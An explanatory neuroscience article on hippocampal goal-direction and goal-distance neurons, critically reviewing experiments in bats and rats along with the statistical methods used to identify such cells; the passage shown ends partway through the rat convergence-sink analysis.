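# Goal-direction and goal-vector neurons in animal navigation

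## Place, direction and distance: what a neural code for a goal must contain

Goal-direction and goal-vector neurons are nerve cells whose firing depends on the direction to an animal's destination, the distance to it, or both. Most of the known examples come from the hippocampus, a curled structure deep in the temporal lobe of the mammalian brain, and from areas connected to it. Rats with hippocampal damage have trouble learning the Morris water maze, a pool in which the animal must find a platform hidden below the surface, so the region matters for reaching places out of sight. In 2024, Basu and Nagel judged in *Neural circuits for goal-directed navigation across species* that how the hippocampus represents those places was still less clear than how it represents the animal's own location.

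### Cells that track the animal itself

An electrode placed beside a neuron picks up its spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. Recording from freely moving rats, John O'Keefe found in 1971 that some hippocampal neurons fire when the animal is in a particular part of its environment. Neuroscientists call these neurons place cells and call the area where each one fires its place field. Different place cells have different fields, so an experimenter can work out where the rat is from which cells are active. When a rat forages in the open, most place cells fire much the same whichever way it faces.

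Head-direction cells, which James Ranck first showed to colleagues in 1984, each fire when the animal faces one particular direction, such as north-east, wherever in the room it stands. The preferred direction depends on landmarks, not magnetism, and if experimenters rotate the landmarks, it usually rotates with them.

In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser and their colleagues described grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells lie in the medial half of the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input. According to Basu and Nagel, the medial half deals mostly with spatial information derived from the animal's own movement, and the lateral half mostly with objects, odours, rewards and the timing of events. Signals from both halves reach CA1, a field of the hippocampus, either directly or through two other fields. Most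 of the recordings described here come from CA1, which provides the hippocampus's main output.

When O'Keefe and the Mosers shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) compared this system to an "inner GPS". The comparison is apt because a GPS receiver computes its own position but needs someone to enter a destination.

A rat might learn to expect food in the north-east corner of a square box in the morning and in the south-west corner in the afternoon. If place cells, head-direction cells and grid cells behave exactly as described above, the same ones fire when the rat is in the middle of the box facing north, whichever corner it is about to visit. Their activity alone would therefore not reveal where it was going. The 2008 review *Complementary Roles of Hippocampus and Medial Entorhinal Cortex in Episodic Memory* treats this as an unresolved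 problem in the theory that place cells form a "cognitive map", the psychologist Edward Tolman's term for an internal map that guides behaviour, because location-related firing shows where the animal is and not where it plans to go.

Real place cells do not always fit the definition. Basu and Nagel review many experiments in which place fields shifted or reorganised when the task changed within the same physical space. The goal may therefore affect place-cell firing, and much of the evidence for goal codes comes from neurons that are also place cells. But these findings concern particular cells in particular tasks, and an effect of the goal has to be shown separately.

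Not every journey requires a goal code. Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues (2023), in *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, sort the ways of reaching a place by what the animal has to know. An animal that can see or hear its goal can steer straight at it. An animal on an odour trail needs to know only that the trail leads to the goal and which way to follow it. Neither has to store the goal's position. The interesting cases are those in which the goal is out of sight and the animal has to work out a course from memory.

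### Two ways to state a direction

The direction of a goal can be defined in two ways. An allocentric direction is relative to the surroundings, such as "north-east" or "towards the window". An egocentric direction is relative to the animal's body, such as "37 degrees to my right".

Put the animal at position $(x, y)$ and the goal at $(x_G, y_G)$. Measure angles anticlockwise from east, so that north is 90 degrees. The allocentric goal direction $\alpha$ is the angle of the arrow from animal to goal, and the length of that arrow is the straight-line distance $d$:

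$$\alpha = \mathrm{angle}(x_G - x,\; y_G - y), \qquad d = \sqrt{(x_G - x)^2 + (y_G - y)^2}$$

The egocentric goal direction $\gamma$ is what remains after subtracting the animal's heading $\varphi$:

$$\gamma = \alpha - \varphi$$

with 360 degrees added or subtracted where necessary so that the result falls between −180 and 180. A positive $\gamma$ means that the goal is to the left, a negative one that it is to the right. Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017), in *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, use these same definitions. Direction and distance taken together make up the goal vector.

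Suppose the animal is at (1, 1), facing north, and the goal is at (4, 5). The goal is 3 units east and 4 units north of the animal, so its distance is 5 units and its allocentric direction is 53.1 degrees, measured counterclockwise from east. Subtracting the animal's heading of 90 degrees gives −36.9 degrees, so the goal is 36.9 degrees to the animal's right.

| Situation | Distance | Allocentric direction | Egocentric direction |
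|---|---|---|---|
| Start: at (1, 1), facing north | 5.0 | 53.1° | 36.9° right |
| Turns on the spot to face east | 5.0 | 53.1° | 53.1° left |
| From the start, walks 2 units north to (1, 3) | 3.6 | 33.7° | 56.3° right |
| From the start, turns to face the goal and walks halfway | 2.5 | 53.1° | 0° |

Turning on the spot changes only the goal's egocentric direction. Walking without turning generally changes its distance, egocentric direction and allocentric direction, but walking straight towards the goal reduces the distance without changing either direction. When an animal circles the goal anticlockwise, the goal stays 90 degrees to its left at a constant distance, while the goal's allocentric direction passes through all 360 degrees.

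The egocentric angle is almost a steering command, since an animal that turns until the angle is zero is facing the goal. The allocentric angle stays the same when the animal turns, so it is better to keep in memory. Converting one into the other requires a head-direction signal. Burgess (2025), in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, describes a model in which neurons sensitive to both an object's direction and the animal's head direction do the conversion. For example, if the animal faces north, an object to its left is to the west. The conversion has to run in both directions, because sensory information and motor instructions are both egocentric. *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* (2026) points out that an animal must convert even a choice made on an allocentric map back into egocentric coordinates before it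 can move.

"Heading" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the direction an animal moves or the direction its head points. A rat can walk north while looking west. Sarel and colleagues calculated heading from the bat's change of position between video frames, partly because their cameras could not resolve head orientation in a large room. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, used the direction of the rat's head. With these two definitions, the same formula gives different angles whenever an animal looks to one side of its path.

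### A route or a vector

Distance is also ambiguous, because it can mean path distance, the length of the route the animal travels to the goal, or Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line to the goal. If a wall makes the animal in the example walk 3 units east and then 4 units north, its path distance is 7, but its Euclidean distance is still 5. At the corner, (4, 1), both are 4. The two can also change in opposite directions. If the only gap in the wall lies to the west, the animal's first steps towards the gap shorten the remaining path but lengthen the straight line to the goal.

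The difference matters because the two classic ideas about how a brain might represent a goal use different measures of distance. In one, described by Sarel and colleagues, place cells activate in sequence from the current location to the goal, so the brain represents the destination by the route to it. This scheme needs no new kind of neuron and can handle walls and dead ends because the route goes round them, but it seems to require that the animal already know the way. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) note in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* that if place-cell sequences merely express paths laid down on earlier trips, something else has to connect them with places the animal has not visited.

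On the other view, the brain holds a goal vector, which consists of two numbers, a direction and a distance. This is more compact than a chain of locations, and it permits shortcuts across unexplored ground. But the vector may point straight at an obstacle, and it contains no information about the way round. Parra-Barrero and colleagues also observe that an animal following a remembered vector has to track its own movement to know when it has arrived, and that errors in this running estimate accumulate, so the method is accurate only over short distances.

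Before anyone had found goal-vector neurons in the hippocampus, Howard, Javadi and colleagues (2014), in *The Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Encode the Path and Euclidean Distances*, looked for neural codes for the two distances in people. Volunteers learned the streets of Soho in London from maps and a walking tour. The next day they watched ten films of journeys through the district while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains, an indirect measure of neural activity. In five films they had to decide at junctions which way led to a goal, while in the other five they watched similar footage and pressed buttons as instructed.

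During travel in the navigation films, activity in the posterior hippocampus rose with the remaining path distance, and activity in the anterior hippocampus rose with the Euclidean distance. When a new goal appeared, the entorhinal cortex responded in proportion to the change in Euclidean distance. When a street was blocked, the right posterior hippocampus responded in proportion to the extra path distance. None of these correlations appeared in the control films. Howard and colleagues concluded that the brain uses representations of both distances at different times during a journey.

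That result makes it hard to treat the two hypotheses as strict rivals. It does not settle what individual neurons do, because each point in such a scan pools the activity of many cells. A region's overall activity could follow the distance to a goal without any one cell having a preferred distance or direction. During travel, the scans linked egocentric goal direction only to activity in the parietal cortex, not in the hippocampal region. But if different cells preferred different goal directions, and together covered every angle, their total activity would be about the same at all angles and a scanner could miss them completely. Finding such cells requires recording from individual neurons with electrodes.

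### How to show that a cell responds to goal direction

The basic tool is the tuning curve, a plot of a cell's firing rate against a variable. Sarel and colleagues divided the egocentric goal direction into 18 bins of 20 degrees. For each bin, they counted the spikes the cell fired while the goal direction was in that bin and divided by the time it spent there. This division is essential because, if an animal faces its goal for most of the session, even a cell that fires at a constant rate will produce most of its spikes while the animal faces the goal.

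A single number then summarises how strongly the curve favours one direction. The mean resultant length, also called the Rayleigh vector length, treats each bin as an arrow that points in the bin's direction $\gamma_j$ and is as long as the firing rate $r_j$ there. Laying all the arrows end to end and dividing the length of the result by the sum of the rates gives

$$R = \frac{\left|\sum_j r_j\, e^{i\gamma_j}\right|}{\sum_j r_j}$$

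where $e^{i\gamma_j}$ is simply a way of writing an arrow of length 1 at angle $\gamma_j$. (Sarel and colleagues multiply by a small correction for the width of the bins, which with 18 bins adds about half a per cent.) A cell that fires equally at all angles scores 0, since the arrows cancel. A cell that fires at one angle only scores 1. Take a cell with rates of 6 spikes per second when the goal is ahead, 3 when it is to the left, 3 when it is to the right and 0 when it is behind. Left and right cancel, 6 remains, the rates add up to 12, and $R$ is 0.5. The measure has a blind spot, because a cell that fires strongly with the goal ahead and equally strongly with the goal behind also scores 0. The same formula works for a plain list of angles, each counted as an arrow of length 1, and papers on goal coding use it both ways.

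Chance alone can produce a high $R$, so a high value is not yet evidence of tuning. One spike always gives $R = 1$, two spikes at random angles give 0.64 on average, and fifty independent spikes at random angles give about 0.13. Real spikes are not independent, because they arrive in bursts, and a burst that lasts for one turn of the body puts many spikes into neighbouring bins. The value of $R$ expected by chance therefore depends on the cell's firing pattern and on how the animal moved.

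The shuffle test estimates that value from the recording itself. Sarel and colleagues joined up all the spikes a cell fired in flight, shifted the train in time by a random amount, and moved whatever ran off the end back to the beginning. The shifted train has the same number of spikes and the same bursts, but they no longer line up with what the bat was doing. They computed $R$ for 1,000 such shifts and called the cell significantly tuned if its real value exceeded 95 per cent of the shifted values.

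About one untuned cell in twenty will pass that test by chance, which is one reason to add further criteria. Sarel and colleagues also required an $R$ above 0.25, more than 50 spikes, and similar tuning curves in the odd and even minutes of the session, with a correlation above 0.5. A cell that meets all of these criteria almost certainly fires in some reliable relation to the animal's behaviour. But shuffling can't show that the relation is to the goal, because shifting the spikes breaks their link with position, heading and speed as well as their link with the goal.

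### Animals face where they are going

Animals with a goal usually turn towards it and go there, which makes the possible neural codes hard to tell apart. Ormond and O'Keefe identify this as a weakness of earlier recordings in bats, mice, monkeys and people. The subjects rarely faced other directions, so nobody could fully assess how the cells fired when the goal was not in front. If the animal in the example always runs straight at its goal, its egocentric goal direction is always 0, so no tuning curve can be drawn. Its heading and its allocentric goal direction are both 53.1 degrees, so an ordinary head-direction cell that prefers 53.1 degrees fires exactly as a goal-direction cell would. Distance has the same problem, since the remaining path and the remaining time shrink together as the reward gets nearer.

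Even a partial correlation between where an animal is and whether it faces the goal can mislead. Suppose a place cell fires at 10 spikes per second in the western half of a room and not at all in the eastern half. The animal spends equal time in each half, but faces the goal 80 per cent of the time in the west and 40 per cent in the east. Averaged over the room, the cell fires at 10 × 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 6.7 spikes per second, when the animal faces the goal, and at 10 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 2.5, when it does not. The cell appears tuned to having the goal ahead, and would pass a shuffle test, even though its firing depends only on place.

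Sarel and colleagues guarded against this by running the calculation for every candidate cell. They first assumed that the cell responded only to place and used the bat's actual movements to work out the goal-direction curve that would result. They then assumed that it responded only to goal direction and worked out the resulting place map. They counted a cell as a goal-direction cell only if goal direction explained its place map better than place explained its goal-direction curve. This strict rule will exclude some neurons that respond to both.

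An allocentric goal-vector cell cannot be distinguished from a place cell while the goal stays fixed. Suppose that a neuron fires when the goal is 5 units away at 53.1 degrees. With the goal at (4, 5), the animal meets that condition only at (1, 1), so the neuron fires just as a place cell with its field there would. If the goal moves to (6, 5), a vector cell fires at (3, 1), while a place cell still fires at (1, 1).

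Analysis has limits, so the most convincing experiments are those that break the link between the animal's behaviour and its goal. Sarel and colleagues put the landing platform in the middle of the room, so that the bats passed it at every angle, and also moved it. Ormond and O'Keefe recorded rats on a maze of raised platforms, where the animals looked around in all directions before each step and often could not step straight towards the goal. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, reanalysed recordings from that maze because head direction, movement direction and goal direction differ there often enough to measure the influence of each.

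## Goal-direction and goal-distance cells in flying bats

Before 2017, the case that the brain represents goal vectors rested on theoretical models and on the behaviour of animals that take shortcuts or head straight home. Nobody had recorded a neuron that encoded such a vector. That year, Sarel and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science reported candidate neurons in CA1 of Egyptian fruit bats.

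### One landing site in the middle of a room

Three adult male bats flew in a dimly lit room 5.8 metres long, 4.6 metres wide and 2.7 metres high. The room had a single landing site about 1.2 metres above the floor, either a platform 40 centimetres square or a ball 15 centimetres across. A bat that landed there got some banana and a rest, but it could choose when to land. The average flight lasted 7.7 seconds and covered 16.4 metres, nearly three times the length of the room, so the bats looped around a good deal before landing. A wireless recorder on each bat's head stored signals from tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires, in CA1. The tetrodes picked up 309 well-separated neurons over all the recording days.

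Placing the landing site in the middle of the room made it possible to distinguish tuning to goal direction from tuning to heading or place. If the site had been against the north wall, a bat with the site ahead would nearly always have been flying north, so a head-direction cell that prefers north would have looked like a cell that prefers a goal straight ahead. With the site in the middle, a bat flying north has it ahead in the southern part of the room, behind in the northern part, to the left on the east side and to the right on the west side. Every heading therefore occurs with every goal direction. So does every place, because a bat two metres east of the site can have it at any angle, depending on which way it is flying.

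Heading was measured more crudely, from the bat's flight path rather than its head. A bat flying a curve may well look at the platform as it passes, so a cell that seems to prefer a goal 40 degrees to the right of the path might depend on the bat's head direction. Sarel and colleagues argue that flight direction may matter more for navigation anyway. That is reasonable for a steering signal, but it leaves open which part of the body the egocentric angle is measured from.

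### Tuning to the goal's direction

Of the 309 neurons, 58 (19 per cent) met all the criteria for a goal-direction cell. The share was similar in the three bats, at 18, 22 and 14 per cent. About 15 untuned cells would pass the shuffle test by chance, and the other criteria would remove some of those, so chance is a poor explanation for the 58.

The preferred angles covered the full circle, though more cells preferred a goal straight ahead than any other angle. Scientific American's *How Do Brain Cells Tell Us Where We're Going?* incorrectly reported that the cells fired only when the bats flew directly towards the landing site. Some cells fire when the goal is 90 degrees to the left and others when it is behind, so their combined activity gives a bat on a detour a measure of how far it has turned away from the goal. The preferences also held steady throughout the flight, so they do not just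 reflect the final approach.

Of the 58 goal-direction cells, 26 showed no significant place tuning and 32 responded to both place and goal direction. Ordinary place cells were more common. Of the 101 neurons with significant place tuning, 69 had no goal-direction tuning.

The main safeguard against mistaking place cells for the 58 cells was the strict rule described earlier, that goal direction must explain a cell's place map better than place explains its direction curve. Sarel and colleagues tested the rule on 5,625 simulated pure place cells with fields all over the room, using the bats' real flight paths, and none passed. The real neurons also gave evidence that they were not just place cells. Cells with a place field fired much less inside it when the bat flew through with the goal in the direction opposite to the preferred one, and many cells preferred a similar angle inside and outside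 the field. The researchers also recalculated the tuning as if each 20-centimetre square of the room in turn were the goal, and found that it was sharpest near the real landing site.

The study ruled out head direction less convincingly than place. In the equivalent comparison, goal direction explained 41 of the 58 cells better, but head direction (approximated by heading) better explained the other 17. Sarel and colleagues kept these 17 cells, although they had excluded every cell that place explained better. Excluding them would reduce the proportion of goal-direction cells from 19 to 13 per cent of the recorded neurons. Only 18 cells, about 6 per cent, were significantly tuned to goal direction but to neither place nor head direction.

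Both comparisons also test only one alternative explanation at a time. A neuron might fire only when the bat is in the western part of the room and flying east. Neither place nor heading alone would explain its firing well, but the landing site would always be ahead when it fired, so it could be mistaken for a goal-direction cell. This is plausible because the same laboratory had earlier reported place cells in bats that are sensitive to head direction. One could rule this out by moving the goal, because such a neuron would keep firing at the same place and heading wherever the landing site was.

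### The goal behind the curtain

Two of the three bats started each recording day with the landing site hidden behind a curtain 3 metres wide and as high as the room. The curtain blocked sight, echolocation and smell. The experimenters randomly changed the site's exact position behind the curtain each day, so the bats had to find the site by flying round either end and then remember where it was. For this analysis Sarel and colleagues used only the parts of the flights in which the bat could not see the goal.

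Of 158 neurons, 43 (27 per cent) were significantly tuned to the direction of the hidden goal. Unlike the cells recorded with the goal in the open, they were not disproportionately tuned to straight ahead. This may be because the bats could not fly straight at a goal behind the curtain.

There is an obvious alternative. A bat that wants to get behind a curtain has to aim for one of its edges, and a smell might leak round an edge too, so the cells might have followed the edge. Three checks count against this:

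- Tuning to the goal was sharper than tuning to the far edge, although the difference was modest (P < 0.03), as one would expect of two points in the same part of the room.
- Tuning to that edge became much weaker once the goal had gone, although the curtain stayed where it was.
- The preferred angle hardly changed between flights that went in from the left and flights that went in from the right.

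The last is the most persuasive, because a cell that tracked the opening the bat was about to use would have shifted its preferred angle from one side to the other.

After the hidden-goal session, the experimenters kept recording and moved the landing site to the centre of the room, so they could compare each cell's tuning to a spot with and without the goal there. Of the 43 cells tuned to the hidden goal, 27 (63 per cent) lost their tuning to that position after the move. Of 31 cells tuned to the central goal, 21 (68 per cent) had shown no tuning to the centre while it was empty. Combined tuning to place and heading cannot explain these changes, but it could explain some of the cells that stayed tuned to an empty spot.

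Some cells changed their tuning abruptly when the goal moved. In a handful, the tuning faded over 10 to 15 minutes, which Sarel and colleagues tentatively interpreted as a memory trace of the old goal.

The bats flew differently in the two sessions, so the researchers checked whether the change in behaviour could explain the loss of tuning. They took each cell's tuning curve from one session and simulated its spikes along the flights of the other. The simulated spikes reproduced the original curve, so the second set of flights would have revealed the tuning if it had still been there.

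Selection bias is a harder problem. Cells chosen for high scores in one session should score lower on average in the next, even if nothing has changed. If selection explained the whole drop, the best-tuned cells should have dropped the most. There was little sign of this for the hidden goal (r = 0.16, P = 0.29). For the central goal, the correlation was 0.31 (P = 0.0503), just short of the usual significance threshold, which suggests that selection inflated the effect somewhat. Better evidence against a pure selection effect comes from 53 neurons recorded through three sessions, with the goal hidden, then central, then hidden again. Tuning to the hidden goal disappeared and then returned, but only eight of these cells were tuned to the hidden goal and seven to the central one.

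Of the 74 goal-direction cells, 60 (81 per cent) responded to only one of the two goals. A cell that signalled only the goal's direction would fire for either landing site. Because mostly different cells are active for each goal, a brain area that uses their output to steer would have to interpret it according to which goal the bat is pursuing. The recordings do not show how it might do so.

The evidence for hidden goals is also weaker than the totals suggest. The proportion of tuned cells was 30 per cent in one bat and 9 per cent in the other, so one animal supplied most of the 43. Although the researchers moved the tetrodes every day, they may have recorded some neurons more than once. When they kept only one day from each tetrode, 16 goal-direction cells remained, and the comparison of the two goal positions included only 8 cells for the central goal and 5 for the hidden one. The results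 looked similar, but I would not trust any percentage from such small groups, especially the share of cells that are specific to one goal.

The experiment shows convincingly that some CA1 firing depends on a goal the bat cannot sense, which requires memory. Sarel and colleagues speculate that this is why rats with hippocampal damage do badly in the water maze. They did not test the idea by silencing or stimulating the cells, and a bat might find the goal just as well without them.

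### Distance to the landing site

To measure distance tuning, Sarel and colleagues aligned all flights that ended on the central goal at the moment of landing and plotted each cell's firing against the length of the remaining flight path. They found 49 neurons (16 per cent) with a clear peak. A cell qualified if its peak was less than 3 metres wide at half height, it fired more than 50 spikes, and it fired within the peak on more than 15 flights. They did not use a shuffle test, so the 16 per cent comes from a looser standard than the 19 per cent for direction.

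Tuning to path distance is strange in this task because the bat chose when to land, so the experimenters could calculate the remaining path only afterwards. At the bats' average speed of 2.6 metres per second, a cell whose firing peaks with 8 metres left to fly reaches that peak about three seconds before landing, when the bat may still be circling. Either the bat had already settled on the rest of its route by then, or its flights tended to end similarly.

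Most of the cells fired hardest within 2 metres of the goal, so a simpler explanation could be that they signal an expected reward. The researchers acknowledge that distance and reward signals are difficult to separate. They did not try to vary the reward, because landing is always rewarding for a tired bat, even without banana. Their evidence against the reward explanation is that almost half the cells preferred distances of more than 2 metres, and some as much as 10.

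That answer works against a signal that rises steadily until the food arrives, but less well against a countdown in which each cell fires at its own interval before the reward. Mice have something close to such a countdown. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reproduces recordings from mice on a virtual track in which some hippocampal cells shifted where they fired whenever the experimenters moved the reward, while ordinary place cells kept firing in the same places. Cells like these would probably pass the bat test as well. Comparing distance with time doesn't settle much either. The bat cells were tuned slightly more narrowly to path distance than to time before landing, but the difference was significant in one statistical test (P < 0.02) and not in another (P = 0.19).

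The researchers made a stronger case against place as an explanation. Because the landing site was fixed, the last metre of every flight lay in the same small area, where a place cell would look just like a distance cell. Sarel and colleagues therefore recorded from a fourth bat in a room with two identical platforms, on the east and west sides. Of its 34 neurons, 5 qualified as distance cells. The two that the researchers present in detail fired shortly before landing on whichever platform the bat had chosen. Their place maps changed with the choice of platform, while their distance curves barely changed. This rules out a fixed place as the explanation for those two cells, but not reward, since each landing ended the same way.

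Path distance also scored higher than Euclidean distance, both among the 49 distance cells and across all 309 neurons. The score was the peak firing rate divided by the average rate over the range of distances. I think it favours path distance to some extent, because the path curves covered 8 metres in 16 bins and the Euclidean curves covered 3.2 metres in 16 bins. For example, a cell that fires at a constant rate over the last metre of a straight approach and nowhere else fills 2 of the 16 path bins, for a score of 8, but 5 of the 16 Euclidean bins, for a score of 3.2. The two distances are equal on a straight approach, so the cell has no preference between them. A preference for path distance may well be real, particularly in the cells that peak far from the goal, but we can infer little from the size of the difference in scores.

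The claim in the paper's title that the hippocampus holds a vectorial representation of goals depends partly on which distance the cells encode. Cells with sharper distance tuning also tended to have sharper direction tuning (r = 0.65), and some fired only at a particular combination of the two. But direction and path length together do not determine a goal's location. A goal that is 30 degrees to the right and seven metres away along the flight path could be in many positions, depending on how the path curves. A goal vector in the strict sense requires direction and Euclidean distance, and Sarel and colleagues show only a couple of example cells for that combination, without a count. They point out that fruit bats fly very straight over long distances in the wild, where path length and Euclidean distance would nearly coincide. That is a fair point, but nobody has recorded these cells on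 such a flight.

Human brain scans give only weak support for a link to the bat goal-distance cells. *Hippocampal and Retrosplenial Goal Distance Coding After Long-term Consolidation* suggests that these cells might underlie the distance signals in human scans, because more of them are active near the goal, so total activity should change with distance. Activity should then rise as the goal gets closer, but in their Soho navigation study, Howard and colleagues found that activity in the posterior hippocampus was higher when more of the path remained. This does not contradict the bat findings, because the scans measure blood flow rather than the number of active CA1 neurons.

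### Later recordings in bats

The best evidence that distance coding in bats does not need a reward comes from the same laboratory. In *Natural switches in behaviour rapidly modulate hippocampal coding*, Sarel, Palgi and colleagues (2022) had pairs of bats fly back and forth along a 135-metre tunnel, so that they often met head-on at a combined speed of about 14 metres per second. The other bat was an obstacle to avoid, but 18 per cent of CA1 pyramidal cells, the region's main output neurons, changed their firing at particular distances from it (cells were counted separately for each flight direction). Many responded before the bats met. Almost none tracked the other bat's position in the tunnel.

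So the bat hippocampus can represent distance to something that offers no food. This makes it more plausible that the 2017 cells represent distance, but doesn't prove it, since different cells in a different task may do different things. Distance is even harder to distinguish from time here than before, because the bats flew at nearly constant speed, so the distance between them and the time to their meeting correlated at 0.9987.

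In the tunnel, this tuning also depended on the situation. When one bat followed another closely in the same direction, which demands less attention, the distance tuning largely disappeared but the place tuning remained. In head-on encounters, cells switched from coding position alone to coding position and distance together in as little as 100 to 200 milliseconds. Such rapid changes are hard to reconcile with a fixed class of distance neurons, and they bear on a disagreement that began when the 2017 results came out. Nachum Ulanovsky, who led the work, told Scientific American that the team had discovered "a totally new kind of neuron". Hugo Spiers, one of the researchers behind the Soho study, called the findings "hugely important" but thought they showed that place cells process more kinds of information than people had believed. I think the evidence better supports Spiers's reading. More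 than half the goal-direction cells were also place cells, and most responded to one goal and not the other, which suggests that goal-direction tuning is a property a neuron has in a given situation.

Michael Yartsev's group at Berkeley has since found that CA1 activity also depends on who is at the destination. In *Neural representation of human experimenters in the bat hippocampus* (Snyder, Qi and Yartsev, 2024), bats flew to two people who held out fruit and swapped places every five minutes. Of the 244 neurons that could be analysed, 117 (48 per cent) fired differently depending on which person stood at the landing point, although the flight paths were nearly identical. In most of these cells the effect appeared at only one location. *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour in bats* (Forli and Yartsev, 2023) reports a similar effect in groups of bats. By a strict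 criterion, 41 per cent of the neurons tested changed their firing according to whether one particular bat was at the landing spot, and about half of these effects appeared around take-off, at the other end of the flight from that bat.

These results qualify the finding that goal-direction cells are specific to one goal. Moving the platform from behind the curtain to the open centre changed its position, but also its surroundings and perhaps what the bat expected to find there. Some of the 63 per cent of cells that lost their tuning may have responded to those differences. The Berkeley bats repeated the same few paths very precisely, which is ideal for comparing two people at one spot. Their flights cannot replace the 2017 experiment, though, because such repetition makes it impossible to separate goal direction from place. Work on sequences of activity in flying bats, such as *Replay and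 representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* (Forli, Fan and colleagues, 2025), concerns a different kind of code. The count of goal-direction cells therefore still comes from the original three bats.

Dotson and Yartsev (2022), in *Nonlocal Spatiotemporal Representation in the Hippocampus of Freely Flying Bats*, offer what may be the most serious alternative interpretation of these cells. They report that CA1 activity mostly represents positions up to several metres from the bat, especially positions it is about to reach, and that this happens during random exploration as well as flights to a goal. Suppose a cell represents the landing site and fires one second before the bat gets there. If the bat flies at 2.6 metres per second, the cell will fire 2.6 metres from the site, whatever side the bat approaches from, and will look like a neuron that prefers a goal 2.6 metres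 straight ahead.

That could explain part of the excess of cells tuned to a goal straight ahead and part of the crowding of distance cells near the goal. It less easily explains cells that prefer a goal to the side or behind. It also doesn't easily explain the results when the goal was moved, because a cell that anticipates a fixed place should still fire when the bat flies towards that place and finds it empty, unless the cell changes its place when the goal moves. Something similar happened in rats when Ormond and O'Keefe moved the goal. The points on which the place cells' directional firing converged moved towards the new goal.

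## Rat place cells whose firing points to a location near the goal

Sarel and colleagues started from the landing site and looked for neurons tuned to its direction. For each place cell, Ormond and O'Keefe instead searched the whole recording area for the point relative to which the cell's directional firing was sharpest, and only then checked where those points lay. They recorded 456 place cells in CA1 of five rats, on a maze that gave the animals time to look away from the goal.

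### A maze made of two-way choices

The honeycomb maze is made of adjoining hexagonal platforms that a computer can raise or lower separately. O'Keefe's laboratory first built a version with 37 platforms, which Wood, Bauza and colleagues described in 2018 in *The honeycomb maze provides a novel test to study hippocampal-dependent spatial navigation*. The version used for the recordings had 61 platforms and was about 2 metres across.

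A trial begins with the rat on a single raised platform. Two neighbouring platforms rise, and the rat steps onto one of them. After it has stayed there for five seconds, the other two platforms sink. After another 4 to 10 seconds, two new neighbours rise. This repeats until the rat reaches the goal platform, where it gets honey-flavoured corn flakes. The computer chooses each pair roughly at random, but at least one of the two must be closer to the goal than the rat is. The experimenters wiped the maze and rotated it by 30 degrees after every fourth trial, so that rats could not follow a scent trail to the food.

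The correct choice is the platform closer to the goal. Since all steps have the same length $s$, this is always the platform whose direction makes the smaller angle $\theta$ with the direction of the goal. If the goal is at distance $d$, the distance after the step is

$$d' = \sqrt{d^2 + s^2 - 2ds\cos\theta}$$

which grows as $\theta$ grows from 0 to 180 degrees. A rat can therefore solve the maze without planning a route, as long as it can tell which of two directions is closer to that of the goal.

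The delays matter most for the recordings because a waiting rat circles the edge of its platform and looks out in all directions, often turning through a full circle. This let the experimenters measure how a cell fired at one spot when the goal was ahead, to the side or behind. Two lights on the rat's head showed which way the head pointed.

Performance on the maze also depends on the hippocampus. Wood and colleagues compared eight rats that had lost between 48 and 94 per cent of the hippocampus with eight that had sham surgery. The rats with hippocampal damage learned much less well, and half of them scored at chance.

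### How to find a convergence sink

Suppose a place cell fires on ten platforms, and an arrow on each one shows the average direction the rat's head pointed when the cell fired. If all ten arrows point to the same spot, that spot is the cell's convergence sink, or ConSink. The name fits these cells, which prefer the sink straight ahead, but other cells prefer it at a different angle. If a cell prefers the sink 90 degrees to the left, the arrows run anticlockwise around it, and if a cell prefers it behind, they point away from it. The search finds all of these cells because it looks for a point that stays at a constant angle to the rat's head when the cell fires, whatever that angle is.

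Ormond and O'Keefe laid a 34 by 29 grid of 986 candidate points, about 7 centimetres apart, over the camera's field of view, covering the maze and the area around it. For each point, they calculated its egocentric direction at the time of every spike the cell fired, then sorted the angles into 24 bins of 15 degrees.

The next step corrects for how long the rat faced in each direction. Suppose a cell fired 90 spikes on platform A and 10 on platform B, and the rat faced roughly towards the candidate location for 60 per cent of its time on A and 20 per cent of its time on B. A cell that was not tuned to direction would then have fired about 90 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 56 spikes while the rat faced the candidate and 44 while it faced away. If the real counts are 56 and 44, dividing real by expected gives 1 in both cases, so there is no tuning. If they are 84 and 16, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.36, so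 the cell fires more than expected when the candidate is ahead. Because the expected counts are calculated separately for each platform, a cell does not appear tuned merely because it fires mainly where the rat tends to face the candidate.

The researchers computed the mean resultant length of the corrected distribution for each of the 986 candidates and chose the one with the highest value as the cell's candidate sink.

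Choosing the best of many candidate points inflates the result, because even a cell with no directional tuning will score fairly well somewhere on the grid by luck. If each point has a 5 per cent chance of passing its own shuffle test, the chance that at least one of 20 independent points passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The 986 candidates are far from independent, since two points 7 centimetres apart lie in almost the same direction from most of the maze, so it is hard to say how many independent chances they amount to.

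Searching a whole grid of locations can turn up a high value by chance. To account for this, Ormond and O'Keefe scrambled the head directions so that they no longer matched the rat's positions, ran the entire search again, and kept the highest value. They did this 1,000 times for each cell. A cell passed if the highest value from its real data exceeded 95 per cent of the highest values from its scrambled data. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes the same method for brain scans, where researchers test many points in an image at once.

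Scrambling, however, breaks up the bursts that can make an untuned cell look tuned. Ormond and O'Keefe therefore added a second test that shifted the spikes in time by at least 60 seconds, which kept the bursts intact. But they recalculated the tuning only at the sink they had already chosen, so they compared the best of 986 real values with shifted values from one fixed point. Requiring cells to pass both tests helps, but neither test both repeats the search and preserves the bursts, so the true rate of false positives could be higher than 5 per cent. Shifting the spikes and then repeating the whole search would have done both.

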